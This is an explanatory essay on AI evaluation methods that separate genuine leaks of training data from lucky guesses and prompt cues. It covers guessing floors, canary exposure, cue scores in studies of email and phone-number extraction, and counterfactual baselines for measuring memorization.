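# Telling Leaked Knowledge from Lucky Guesses in AI Safety Evaluations

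## What a right answer can and cannot show

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies train these models on enormous collections of text, some of it private, copyrighted or dangerous, and evaluators then question the finished model to find out what it has kept. In most tests, the evaluator asks for something, compares the output with the true answer, and takes a match as a sign that the model holds the information. This conclusion is a leak claim, meaning a claim that a model's output shows it holds a specific piece of information from its training data or from the hidden instructions that a company places before the user's first message.

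A right answer alone doesn't show that knowledge leaked, because a model can also guess the answer or work it out. The guessing floor is the success rate a model would reach on the test without the leaked knowledge. Picking at random among four options gives 25%. A real model's floor can be higher if careless question writing makes the right option stand out, or lower if a tempting wrong option draws most of the guesses.

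### From probabilities to memorized text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine a probability for every possible next token given the text so far. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) gives the example of "The dog barked at the", after which a model may give "cat" a higher probability than "chair" or "moon". A decoding rule picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the process repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt always yields the same output. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the output can differ from run to run.

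The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. For a continuation $y$ of $\ell$ tokens after a prompt $p$:

$$q(y \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{\ell} q(y_t \mid p, y_{<t})$$

The probability of reproducing a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls quickly as the passage gets longer. If each token has a 50% chance, the model reproduces a given ten-token passage about once in a thousand attempts and a given fifty-token passage about once in a quadrillion. At 99% per token, it reproduces the fifty-token passage 60% of the time. But predictable wording also gets high probabilities. At 90% per token, the model reproduces a ten-token stock phrase about a third of the time, and it can do so without having seen the particular document that contains it.

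Memorization, loosely defined, means that training has led a model to give unusually high probability to a specific sequence from its training data. It is a property of the weights, but researchers usually can't detect it there directly, so they look for it in outputs. Training-data extraction means prompting a model so that it reproduces what it memorized, though some memorized text never appears under any prompt researchers try. *FictionalQA* (2025) separates verbatim memorization, where the model can reproduce the exact wording, from factual memorization, where it reproduces the content in other words. A model won't produce a long paragraph word for word by chance, but it could guess the answer to a factual question, which is often a single name or date.

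To claim that a model memorized an item is also to claim that the item was in its training data. Items in the training data are called members, and all others are non-members. Outsiders can seldom check whether an item is a member because most developers don't disclose their sources, as NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), guidance from the US standards institute, points out. Evaluators then have to infer from the model's output what was in the data. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) makes this inference only when the match is so long and so close that memorization is by far the most plausible explanation.

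Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove information from a trained model. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) gives a strict definition, in which the developer names a forget set, the data whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, the rest of the training data. Unlearning succeeds if the resulting model is approximately indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Many methods called unlearning do something else, such as teaching the model to refuse, or making certain answers less likely while leaving the underlying information in place.

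*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes dangerous-capability evaluations as measuring whether a system is nearing a level of ability that would enable severe harm, for instance by helping an amateur build a biological weapon. AI companies increasingly rely on outside evaluators for these assessments before they release a model, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Testing the harmful task itself is often unethical or too expensive, so evaluators use proxy tasks. When the proxy is a set of short-answer questions, a system can again get some right by guessing.

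### Four routes to a right answer

*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a model completing "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" to show that the same correct answer can have several origins. For leak testing, there are four possible origins.

A model that correctly says Lindgren was born in Sweden may be recalling that fact from its training data. It may instead infer the answer from general knowledge, having learned that she wrote in Swedish and lived in Stockholm but not where she was born. It may also deduce the answer from the wording of the prompt. Her name looks Swedish, and a model that relied on the name would do equally well with an invented author who had a similar name. In a multiple-choice version, Sweden might be the only Nordic country listed. Finally, the model may guess Sweden by luck.

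A cue is anything in the prompt that helps a model work out the answer without already knowing it. The line between inference and deduction from cues is not perfectly sharp, since recognizing a name as Swedish also takes some knowledge of the world. One workable test is whether the model would still succeed if the prompt were reworded to remove the cue. An extreme cue is the answer itself. If a model repeats a passage that the evaluator pasted into the prompt, it has shown only that it can copy.

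Each route supports different claims:

| Route | The model memorized this item | The model has a dangerous capability | Unlearning failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving the specific item | Yes | Yes, if the item is dangerous | Yes, if only the forget set contained it |
| Inferring it from general knowledge | No | Yes, if the result is dangerous | Only if a model retrained without the forget set couldn't do the same |
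| Deducing it from the prompt or options | No | No | No |
| Luck | No | No | No |

The second row causes most of the confusion. Someone who wants to make a weapon doesn't care whether the model recites a protocol or reasons its way to one, so inference counts fully toward dangerous capability, but not at all toward memorization. Privacy doesn't fit neatly into either category. NIST warns that a model may combine scattered information to correctly infer sensitive facts about a person that its training data never contained. This exposes the person, but it would be false to report that the model had memorized their record.

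A model that deduces the right answer from the options, for example by spotting the odd one out, shows test-taking skill. This doesn't count as capability because a user with a real problem doesn't have a list of four answers that includes the right one.

Unlearning succeeds to the extent that the model behaves like one retrained without the forget set. The retrained model can still give partly correct or sensible answers about the forget set's subject, so Yoon and colleagues object to treating a lower score as automatically better. A model that refuses every question on the subject scores zero, but it may resemble the retrained model less than a model that answers some of them correctly.

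A lucky guess doesn't show that a model knows anything. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) summarizes the philosopher Robert Nozick as holding that such a guess isn't knowledge because nothing justifies it. But an evaluator can't tell from the output whether an answer was justified, because all four routes produce the same word.

### Confabulation

A language model's guess has the same form as a real answer, so it can't be recognized as a guess by its form. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave a different date on each of three attempts, all well formed and all wrong.

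The term for this is confabulation. It comes from neurology, where it refers to patients filling gaps in memory with invented events, without intending to deceive anyone. NIST uses it for false content that a system presents confidently. Leak testing requires a slightly wider definition that covers any fluent, specific output the model made up and presents as fact, whether or not it is true. A made-up birthday is right about one time in 365, and the model produces that correct answer the same way it produces the wrong ones.

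Models confabulate partly because they generate whatever is statistically likely, and a likely sentence can be false. Kalai and colleagues add that most tests reward guessing. A right answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Developers who tune their models to such tests end up with models that guess. The guesses also tend to be specific, because an answer like "September 30" can earn the point and one like "sometime in autumn" can't.

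Fluent guesses persuade people for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that readers tend to overestimate how often a model is right, and that longer explanations raise their confidence even when the extra length doesn't improve the answer. The model's tone is a poor warning of error, since about three quarters of the wrong answers in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) carried no hedge. A model may also invent reasoning or citations to go with an invented answer, and these look like corroboration.

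A capable model's guesses are more likely to be right because it draws them from plausible answers rather than from all possible strings. Asked for a company's support address, it will probably write the word "support" followed by the company's domain, and that address may well exist. People who defend models against memorization claims sometimes invoke the monkey at a typewriter, who produces any text at all given enough time. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) reject this comparison in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, because a good model produces fluent, grammatical text even without memorization. They are arguing against the excuse that a model which reproduces a long passage merely got lucky. But their observation also weakens some claims of memorization, since anyone who computes the guessing floor as if the model typed at random will set it far too low.

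### What one right answer is worth

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 10,000 items, with one four-option question each, and 1% of the items have leaked. Suppose the model answers correctly on every leaked item and guesses on the rest, getting 25% of them right. It then gets 100 right answers on leaked items and 2,475 on the other 9,900, so just under 4% of its 2,575 right answers reflect a leak.

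Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result for any values. Write $\pi$ for the share of items that have leaked, $h$ for the chance of a right answer on a leaked item, and $g$ for the guessing floor:

$$P(\text{leak} \mid \text{right}) = \frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi)\,g} = \frac{0.01 \times 1}{0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.25} \approx 0.039$$

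If we instead ask for a secret of ten random digits, the floor falls to one in ten billion. With the same model and the same 1% share of leaks, a right answer now almost certainly means a leak, and the chance that it doesn't is about one in a hundred million. A right answer multiplies the odds of a leak by $h/g$, which is 4 for the multiple-choice question and ten billion for the digits.

The strength of the second result depends on whether the digits are random and how often the evaluator tries. Phone numbers and dates follow patterns that a model can exploit. A million attempts at the same secret raise the floor to about one in ten thousand, and the probability of a leak after a hit drops to 99%, which is still strong evidence. The assumed share of leaks matters much more when the floor is high. If a fifth of the items had leaked instead of 1%, a right answer to the four-option question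 would mean a leak half the time.

The 2,475 lucky answers are false positives, cases in which a test indicates a leak when there is none. The false-positive rate is the share of unleaked items on which this happens, here 25%. It is easy to confuse with the share of indicated leaks that are false, here 96%. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), an early paper in the field, reported many false positives, passages to which the model assigned high probability without having memorized them.

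The example gives the floor, but in practice an evaluator has to estimate it, usually with controls. A control is a non-member that the evaluator chooses and scores in the same way as the items under suspicion. Since the model can't have memorized the controls, its success on them indicates how often it can answer correctly from predictability and cues alone.

An evaluator can overcount or undercount leaks. Treating all 2,575 right answers as leaks would include lucky guesses, while dismissing them all as luck would miss 100 real leaks. Evaluators can also undercount if some supposed controls were in the training data, because the model does well on them, which raises the estimated floor and hides real leaks. Weak tests lower the count too. If the prompts bring out only half of what has leaked, and the model guesses on the other half with the usual 25% success, $h$ is 0.625. A wrong answer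 to the four-option question then lowers the probability of a leak only from 1% to about 0.5%.

Cooper and colleagues find both mistakes in recent research on memorization, where some studies overstate extraction and others dismiss it as unreliable evidence. They say researchers in the field would rather miss a leak than declare a false one. That preference is reasonable in a copyright dispute but harder to defend in a test for weapons knowledge, where missing a leak may do more harm.

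## Choosing test items that cannot be guessed or worked out

An evaluator who wants right answers to be evidence of leaked knowledge should start by choosing what to ask. Most real secrets are harder to guess than the four-option question in the earlier example and easier than the ten random digits. But some secrets that look as hard to guess as the digits are nearly as easy as the four-option question.

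### Measuring a secret in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about a value before learning it. If a secret has $N$ equally likely values, its entropy is $\log_2 N$ bits, and each additional bit halves the chance that a single guess succeeds.

A birth year has little entropy. A guesser who knows only that a person is of working age has about 50 possible years to choose from, or 5.6 bits. If the prompt also shows that the person finished school in 2003, three or four years remain plausible and the entropy drops to 2 bits at most. A random nine-digit number has a billion possible values, or 29.9 bits, and a prompt can reduce that only by revealing digits.

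A work email address may run to twenty characters or more, but most of them follow from the owner's name and employer. In *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, Huang, Shao and Chang (2022) wrote a simple program that found the most common pattern in five addresses from the same domain and applied it to a new name. Its single guess was right 47% of the time, about as often as a guess at one random bit.

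When some values are more likely than others, entropy becomes an average, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of value $i$. This average can make a secret look safer than it is. Suppose half the owners of a device keep the factory PIN and the other half choose at random among a million codes. Anyone who tries the factory PIN is right half the time, but the entropy is about 11 bits, the same as if the PIN were chosen at random from about two thousand codes. For leak testing, a more useful figure is $-\log_2 p_{\max}$, where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the most likely value. In this example, it is 1 bit.

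All these figures depend on what the guesser already knows. For a language model, that includes the prompt and whatever it has learned about the world. A diagnosis may be one of thousands, but it is much easier to guess once the prompt lists the patient's medication.

### Canaries and exposure

A developer can avoid these difficulties by inventing the secret. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced canaries, random strings that a developer plants in the training data and looks for after training. In one experiment they completed the phrase "The random number is" with nine random digits and added the sentence to a small collection of financial news. Once they had trained a model on it, they ranked all billion possible versions of the sentence by the probability the model gave them. The exposure of a canary $c$ follows from its rank, where rank 1 is the most probable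 version and $N$ is the number of possible versions:

$$\text{exposure}(c) = \log_2 N - \log_2 \text{rank}(c)$$

A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values. If the planted code is 25th in the model's ranking, its exposure is $13.3 - 4.6 \approx 8.6$ bits. Someone working down that ranking would find the code in 25 attempts, compared with about 5,000 on average for blind guessing.

In the nine-digit experiment, the planted number, 281265017, ranked first, which gives the maximum exposure of 29.9 bits. The runner-up differed from it by one digit and was about 15 times less probable. But a user who typed the opening words and let the model choose the most probable digit at each step wouldn't have seen the planted number, because the most likely first digit was 0. Measuring exposure can therefore detect memorization that ordinary questioning misses.

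Ranking also corrects for predictable wording, which can get a high probability without having been memorized. All the versions share the same wording and differ only in their random digits, so the unplanted numbers serve as controls.

A canary that nobody planted still has a positive exposure on average. Its rank is equally likely to be anything from 1 to $N$, so rank divided by $N$ behaves like a random number $u$ between 0 and 1, and the average exposure is

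$$\int_0^1 -\log_2 u \; du = \frac{1}{\ln 2} \approx 1.44 \text{ bits}$$

Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, derives this figure but prefers the median, which is 1 bit by chance and less sensitive to a few extreme values. By the same reasoning, one unplanted canary in four reaches 2 bits, one in eight reaches 3, and about one in a thousand reaches 10. Carlini and colleagues saw an exposure of 3 bits after one pass through the training data and took it as a sign that memorization had begun. A single reading of that size is weak evidence, but they also found stronger evidence, since exposure jumped each time the model trained on the canary.

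Listing every alternative takes a lot of computation, so many evaluators compare the canary with a sample of them. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) uses 256 fresh canaries as its sample, which caps exposure at about 8 bits. An unplanted canary would still come first about once in 257 tries, so such a benchmark needs many canaries before a few top readings mean much.

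Carlini and colleagues also tested secrets that nobody had planted. US regulators had published several hundred thousand emails during their investigation of the energy company Enron, and some contained credit card and social security numbers. The researchers trained separate models on the emails of individual employees and measured the exposure of ten of these numbers, which ranged from 10 to 52 bits. They extracted three in full. Such numbers aren't entirely random, so a model that had learned only which digit usually comes first on a credit card could gain up to 3.3 bits of exposure without memorizing any card. That is small compared with 52 bits, but it would triple the exposure expected by chance.

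Even a random secret is a poor test item if the prompt contains it. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) planted four-digit codes in data for fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model to a task. Each example paired a bank customer's query with the response the model should learn to give, which always included the code. In one version of the data, the query also contained the code, and in the other, the researchers had blanked it out there.

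They then tested both groups of models with the code hidden. After training with visible codes, median exposure stayed below 1.2 bits, close to the chance median, even when each code had appeared 64 times. After training with blanked-out codes, it reached the maximum of 13.3 bits by 16 appearances. The first group had learned to copy the code from the prompt, and when the researchers put a different code in the query, the model reproduced the new one every time. An evaluator who left the codes in the test prompts would have recorded perfect recall from a model that had memorized almost nothing, and an evaluator who planted only visible codes might have approved a training procedure that makes models memorize other secrets completely.

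The other canaries in the training data also affected the result. Blanked-out codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 bits when every canary appeared four times, but reached the maximum when the data also contained canaries repeated more often. Low exposure for one set of canaries is therefore weak evidence that a company's customer records are safe.

### Email addresses that follow from names

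Only someone who controls the training data can plant canaries. Outside evaluators have to test secrets that are already in the data, and they often choose email addresses because a program can easily find them in text. The Enron emails are a popular source because they are public and many models were trained on them.

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models whose training data included the Enron emails. They first discarded every Enron address. Those addresses consist of a first name, a dot and a last name, so a model can work them out without having memorized them, and the researchers thought including them would make the analysis meaningless. That left 3,238 pairs of a name and an outside address.

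Given the 200 tokens that came before an address in the original emails, the largest model, with 2.7 billion weights, completed 285 addresses correctly, or 8.8%. Most of these followed one of 28 common patterns for building an address from a name, such as an initial followed by a surname. The other 42 are harder to explain as guesses, unless the preceding text already contained the address.

Given only a name, the model almost never produced the right address. With the most successful prompt, which imitated the header of a forwarded message, it got 1.24% right. Huang and colleagues then repeated the test with the same number of addresses from outside the training data, and the model got 0.19% right. If that is how often guessing succeeds, guessing accounts for roughly one in six or seven of the correct answers, and the rest point to memorization.

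Success rose to 37% when the prompt listed five other people's addresses at the same domain, but this was ten percentage points below what the pattern-copying program achieved with the same five examples. Without that comparison, the 37% would look like an alarming leak. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models do memorize addresses but are poor at connecting them with their owners, so an attacker has little chance of extracting a particular person's address.

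Later studies using the Enron test have varied in how carefully they guard against guessing. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad safety benchmark, also drops the addresses at Enron. *BEAVER* (2025) reuses the *DecodingTrust* prompts that contain five addresses from the target's own domain, the condition in which the simple program had beaten the models. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) reports a "leakage rate" that averages how often the model gets the whole address, the username (the part before the @ sign) and the domain right. A model that always wrote the correct domain but never the correct username would have a leakage rate of 33% without revealing a complete address.

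Phone numbers make better test items than email addresses because they are seldom related to their owners' names. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) found that a model with 20 billion weights correctly predicted about 3% of email addresses and 1% of phone numbers. The correct phone numbers are harder to explain as guesses based on the owners' names.

### Limiting the cues

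Huang and colleagues dealt with the most obvious pattern by leaving out one company's addresses. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how much of each answer the prompt reveals. The researchers collected names, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages from mC4, a public collection of web pages, and tested three multilingual models trained on it: mGPT2 (560 million weights) and two versions of mGPT3 (1.3 billion and 13 billion).

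Their cue score is the length of the longest unbroken run of characters that the prompt $p$ and the secret $s$ have in common, divided by the length of the secret:

$$c(s,p) = \frac{\text{LCS}(s,p)}{|s|}$$

LCS stands for longest common substring. The researchers ignore capitalization, spaces and punctuation, and for phone numbers they compare only digits. For email addresses, they score the parts before and after the @ sign separately, leave out endings such as ".com", and average the two scores, weighted by length.

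Suppose Tova Brennick's Gmail username is her first and last name, and the prompt reads "name: Tova Brennick, email:". The prompt contains all 12 letters of the username. It also contains four of the five letters of "gmail", because "email" ends in "mail". The score is $(12 + 4)/17 \approx 0.94$. Luo and colleagues suspect that the overlap between "email" and "gmail" affects the models too, since English prompts produced more correct Gmail addresses than prompts in the other languages.

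In the first test, the models saw the 100 tokens that preceded each address or number on the original web page. Successes were rare, and the prompts behind them had given away most of the answer:

| Model | Secret | Correct | Average cue score, correct answers | Average cue score, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT3, 13 billion | Email | 527 (1.08%) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| mGPT3, 13 billion | Phone | 118 (0.23%) | 0.85 | 0.18 |
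| mGPT3, 1.3 billion | Email | 364 (0.75%) | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| mGPT3, 1.3 billion | Phone | 91 (0.19%) | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| mGPT2, 560 million | Email | 111 (0.23%) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| mGPT2, 560 million | Phone | 17 (0.03%) | 0.89 | 0.18 |

When Luo and colleagues counted only items with a cue score below 0.5, the success rate for email addresses fell almost to zero in every language. Nearly all the correct phone numbers also disappeared. Many of them came from pages where a fax number or neighbouring extension that differed by only a digit or two appeared just before the target number. French pages accounted for half of the largest model's correct phone numbers because they contained many such near-duplicates.

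In the second test, the prompt gave a person's name, and in some versions their phone number, and asked for their email address. Across six wordings, the largest model produced 172 correct addresses, a success rate of 0.06%. Of these, 143 were Gmail addresses, and the names in the prompts contained on average 95% of the username. Gmail addresses also made up about 80% of the other two models' correct answers. When the researchers asked for phone numbers instead, the few correct answers were all in Russian, and in each case the prompt included an email address that contained the phone number.

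Luo and colleagues' most informative check used 16,826 items that the models had not trained on. They gathered these in the same way and removed any email address that also occurred in the training data. At every level of the cue score, the models' success rate on these items was almost the same as on items from the training data. If memorization had produced many of the correct answers, the models should have done visibly better on the training data.

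They also asked the models to list email addresses or phone numbers, with no name or context. Fewer than 1% of the outputs matched real entries, and the addresses were often generic ones that began with "info" or "service". The largest model wrote 2,074 real phone numbers, but that count alone is weak evidence of leaked knowledge, since a model that writes well-formed numbers will produce some real ones by luck.

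Luo and colleagues conclude that cues explain earlier reports of leaked personal data better than memorization does. Huang and colleagues agree with them that naming patterns account for most addresses a model produces from a name. But Huang and colleagues found a success rate six times higher on training data than on unseen addresses, while Luo and colleagues found hardly any difference.

Repetition may explain part of this. Half of the Enron addresses appeared six times or fewer in the emails, but those that GPT-Neo produced from the forwarded-message prompt appeared a median of about 20 times and a mean of 184. That prompt also reproduced a format in which the addresses had appeared repeatedly. A model that has memorized the address of someone who wrote hundreds of emails may pose little danger to a person whose address appears once on a web page.

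### How far the result reaches

A high cue score shows that a model could have worked out an address, but the model may also have memorized it. The test can't show which happened for these items, and they are common. More than half of the addresses in Huang and colleagues' data follow a recognizable pattern. Luo and colleagues describe success at low cue levels as a necessary condition for claiming memorization. That is reasonable, but concluding that people with name-based addresses face no risk would require more evidence.

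The comparison with unseen items partly fills this gap, because it also covers addresses with high cue scores, but it rests on few correct answers. If models complete about 1% of unseen items from context, there would be around 180 correct answers, and chance alone could move that number by 15% in either direction. For the test with names, a success rate of 0.06% would mean about ten correct answers per wording. The comparison can therefore rule out memorization as the main source of success, but it could miss memorization that accounts for one correct answer in ten.

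The cue score counts shared characters, so it also misses cues that share none with the answer. For example, a name in Cyrillic letters has no characters in common with an email address that spells it in Latin ones, but a capable model can easily convert one to the other. One of the correct answers from the largest model was a Belarusian email address with a cue score of 0. The model may have memorized the address or transliterated a name, and the score can't distinguish the two. An evaluator would have to read the few correct answers with low cue scores one by one.

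The models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026. Huang and colleagues found that their smallest model completed 1.1% of addresses from context and their largest completed 8.8%, so current systems may well memorize more than mGPT did. When Luo and colleagues repeated their tests on GPT-J, an English model with 6 billion weights trained on the Enron emails, the average cue score was 0.77 for correct answers and 0.55 for failures. That is only about half the gap for mGPT, so memorization could explain more of GPT-J's correct answers.

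But larger models are also better at guessing. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash to classify people by surname. The model was as accurate for surnames missing from the US census list, which it is least likely to have memorized, as for the rest. With a current model, a rise in correct addresses could therefore come from memorization or better guessing, and a floor measured on mGPT would be too low.

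Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only what models learn in their initial training. Many companies add customer records and internal emails during fine-tuning, and Schwarzschild and colleagues' experiments show that a model can memorize a random code during fine-tuning after the code appears 16 times. Guessable items are a problem in fine-tuning studies too. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) reports that a fine-tuned GPT-4 gave correct email addresses for 10 of 20 researchers, but only 2 of those addresses were hard to guess. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) uses Enron addresses and derives each owner's name from the address, so the username can always be worked out from the name. The study includes controlled variants of the data to separate the effect of this pattern from the effect of exposure to the particular person's address.

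### When a correct guess does harm

People whose details a model reveals may not care whether it remembered them or worked them out. OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, describes a British user who asked Meta's assistant for a train company's contact details and received a stranger's phone number. According to Ars Technica's *Meta AI says man's number is a company helpline*, Meta said that the number was on the stranger's business website and that its first five digits matched the real helpline's.

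Neither fact shows where the number came from. British phone numbers usually have eleven digits, so a model that started with the right five digits and generated the rest at random would have produced this man's number about once in a million tries. But it would have produced somebody's number far more often, because many of the million possibilities are in use. The man was exposed to calls from strangers either way, but the case is weak evidence of memorization unless someone had singled out his number in advance.

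Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, argue that privacy research focuses on the wrong part of the problem. Of the 1,322 papers they surveyed, 92% dealt with memorization or with protecting users' chats from direct exposure. They treat the inference of personal attributes as a separate kind of privacy incident from the reproduction of training data. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, had already shown that models can infer personal attributes from text that a user supplies, even after standard anonymization.

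Huang and colleagues would answer that an attacker who can guess an address from a name doesn't need a model to do it. This is persuasive for work addresses, given how well their simple program did. It is less persuasive for attributes that a person could infer only by reading a stranger's posts closely, because a model can do that cheaply for thousands of people. An attacker also can't tell from a guess alone whether it is right, which makes it less useful to them but doesn't protect the person whose number was guessed correctly.

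The distinction still matters for the remedy, because removing a record from the training data, or editing the model to forget it, can stop the model from recalling an address but not from deriving it from the owner's name. Luo and colleagues criticize recent work on such editing for treating every correct address as memorized. An evaluator can avoid this mistake by separately reporting how often the model reveals correct personal details, which is relevant to harm, and how far that rate exceeds the guessing floor, which is relevant to leakage.

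## Estimating what the model would say without the data

To report how far a success rate exceeds the guessing floor, an evaluator needs to know the floor for the items tested. For a single item, the floor is what the same model would have output had it never trained on that item. That model rarely exists, so evaluators estimate its output and call the estimate a counterfactual baseline. The most direct method is to train a model without the item. Methods that use a different model, or prompt the existing model differently, need less compute but rely on assumptions that can fail.

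### Training the missing model

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define counterfactual memorization as the difference that training on an item makes to a model's performance on it:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\,[M(A(S), x)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\,[M(A(S), x)]$$

Here $x$ is a document, $S$ is a random subset of the training data, $A(S)$ is the model trained on $S$, and $M$ is a measure of performance. For $M$, the researchers used the share of the document's tokens that the model predicts correctly, given the tokens before each one. The formula averages over many training runs because no single run is typical.

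Retraining separately for every document would be impractical, so the researchers used each training run to gather evidence about all the documents at once. They took about 2.1 million documents from each of three text collections and trained 400 models per collection, each on a random quarter of the documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of about 300.

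Models trained on an old press release in capital letters correctly predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens than models that weren't, which gave it a score of 0.65. A news story about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28. Automated notices about stock options scored only about 0.04, because models that weren't trained on one company's notice were still trained on nearly identical notices for other companies.

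*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models reproduce a text more readily the more often it is duplicated, while Zhang and colleagues found that counterfactual memorization tends to fall with duplication. These results are compatible because a model can memorize a text without depending on any one copy. The evaluator therefore has to decide whether "without the item" means without one copy or without all of them. If a patient wants to know whether one hospital's file caused a leak, the right comparison removes that file, but if a publisher wants to know whether a model has memorized a novel, the comparison should remove every copy.

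A low score can also mean that the text was too difficult. Some badly formatted documents scored low because even the models trained on them couldn't predict them.

The main obstacle is that a commercial system would cost too much to train 400 times for an audit. These models were much smaller, with only about 112 million weights each. They also made 60 passes through their data, many more than large models usually make, so their scores are a poor guide to how much a commercial system memorizes.

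### Randomizing before training

A developer can get much of the same information from a few training runs by randomly choosing in advance which texts to include. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) released pairs of open models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. In each pair, the standard model trained on ordinary web text, and the other trained on the same text with book passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions inserted. The researchers randomly assigned each of these texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer texts at the higher counts. They also removed 7,540 web documents that matched the insertions, so that texts assigned zero appearances were absent from the training data.

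The texts that drew zero serve as controls. In some of the biographies, for instance, the researchers chose names to suit each person's nationality, so a model can infer one from the other just as well in biographies it has never seen.

The 8-billion-weight model trained on the smaller corpus filled in a biography's missing details almost perfectly after 16 appearances when the prompt contained most of the biography, but did much worse when given only a name. In the largest model, standard detection methods ranked a text that had appeared once above an unseen one only 52% to 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After 64 appearances, they almost always ranked the text that had appeared higher.

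Training on an item can even lower performance on it. In one experiment, models were trained on questions from WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, in one format and tested on them in another. They did worse on these questions than on ones they had never seen. An evaluator who knew only that the questions were in the training data might have attributed the models' correct answers to memorization.

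The whole suite took 200,000 hours of computing on A100 chips, or about four months on the researchers' cluster of 64. Researchers can use it to measure the effect of the texts they inserted well, but not the effect of an email that was already in someone else's training data. The measured amounts also don't transfer directly to other models. Wei and colleagues found that the same number of appearances produced less memorization in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion, and commercial models train on many trillions.

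### Deleted text that comes back

Retraining gives a misleading floor if the developer removes an item but leaves close copies of it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded whether it produced the next 25 exactly. Their model with 1.6 billion weights did so for 151,598 documents.

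Researchers deleted every exact copy of a set of 50-token sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. It still completed up to 40% of the sequences. A stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared at least five consecutive tokens with a target sequence, reduced this to about 1%, or roughly 1,500 sequences.

Liu and colleagues searched the training data for neighbours of a random selection of the surviving sequences and found near-duplicates of every one. That is a reason not to treat the 40% as a guessing floor, which would imply that two-fifths of the apparent memorization was something else. Under the strictest filter, more of the survivors were patterns that can be continued from the prompt alone, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case in which a model had creatively composed a text it hadn't seen in some form.

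Cooper and colleagues reply that a near-duplicate of a training text is itself a member, so completing it reflects memorization. They cite the study as wrongly treating extraction as unreliable evidence. This is a little unfair, because Liu and colleagues also describe many of the survivors as "de facto members" of the training set. They mainly object to deciding membership by counting shared runs of tokens. But Cooper and colleagues are right about the 40%, and anyone who used that figure as a floor would dismiss real leaks. Their argument is weaker for the 1%, since a model can continue a count without having seen any particular copy of it.

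Removing near-duplicates has no obvious stopping point. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues took texts too recent for existing models to have seen and made up to 2,000 corrupted versions of each. In one variant, they replaced about half the tokens with random ones. After brief fine-tuning on these versions alone, even a model with half a billion weights could produce the original word for word. In one of their experiments, Cooper and colleagues count a fifty-token passage as a near-duplicate if no more than five tokens differ. By that standard, the original text would be a non-member, although the training data contained the information needed to rebuild it. Ordinary web pages are rarely corrupted so systematically, but they contain excerpts, misspellings and bad transcriptions.

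*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the deletion experiment with less compute by running it alongside many others in a single training run. Its targets were 1,000 sequences that OLMo-2-1B, an open model, had completed exactly. Many were software licences and other boilerplate, including a copyright notice dated 2013. Deleting that notice would probably leave the same notice with the date 2012 or 2014 in the training data, so a researcher who wants a clean baseline has to remove every version.

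### Comparing with a second model

If retraining is too expensive, an evaluator can compare the model with another existing model. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) uses such a comparison to separate unintended memorization, which is information about a specific dataset, from generalization, which is information about the process that generates such data. One of its examples is a training document that gives the value of $2^{100}$. A model that can do arithmetic could produce all 31 digits without having seen them.

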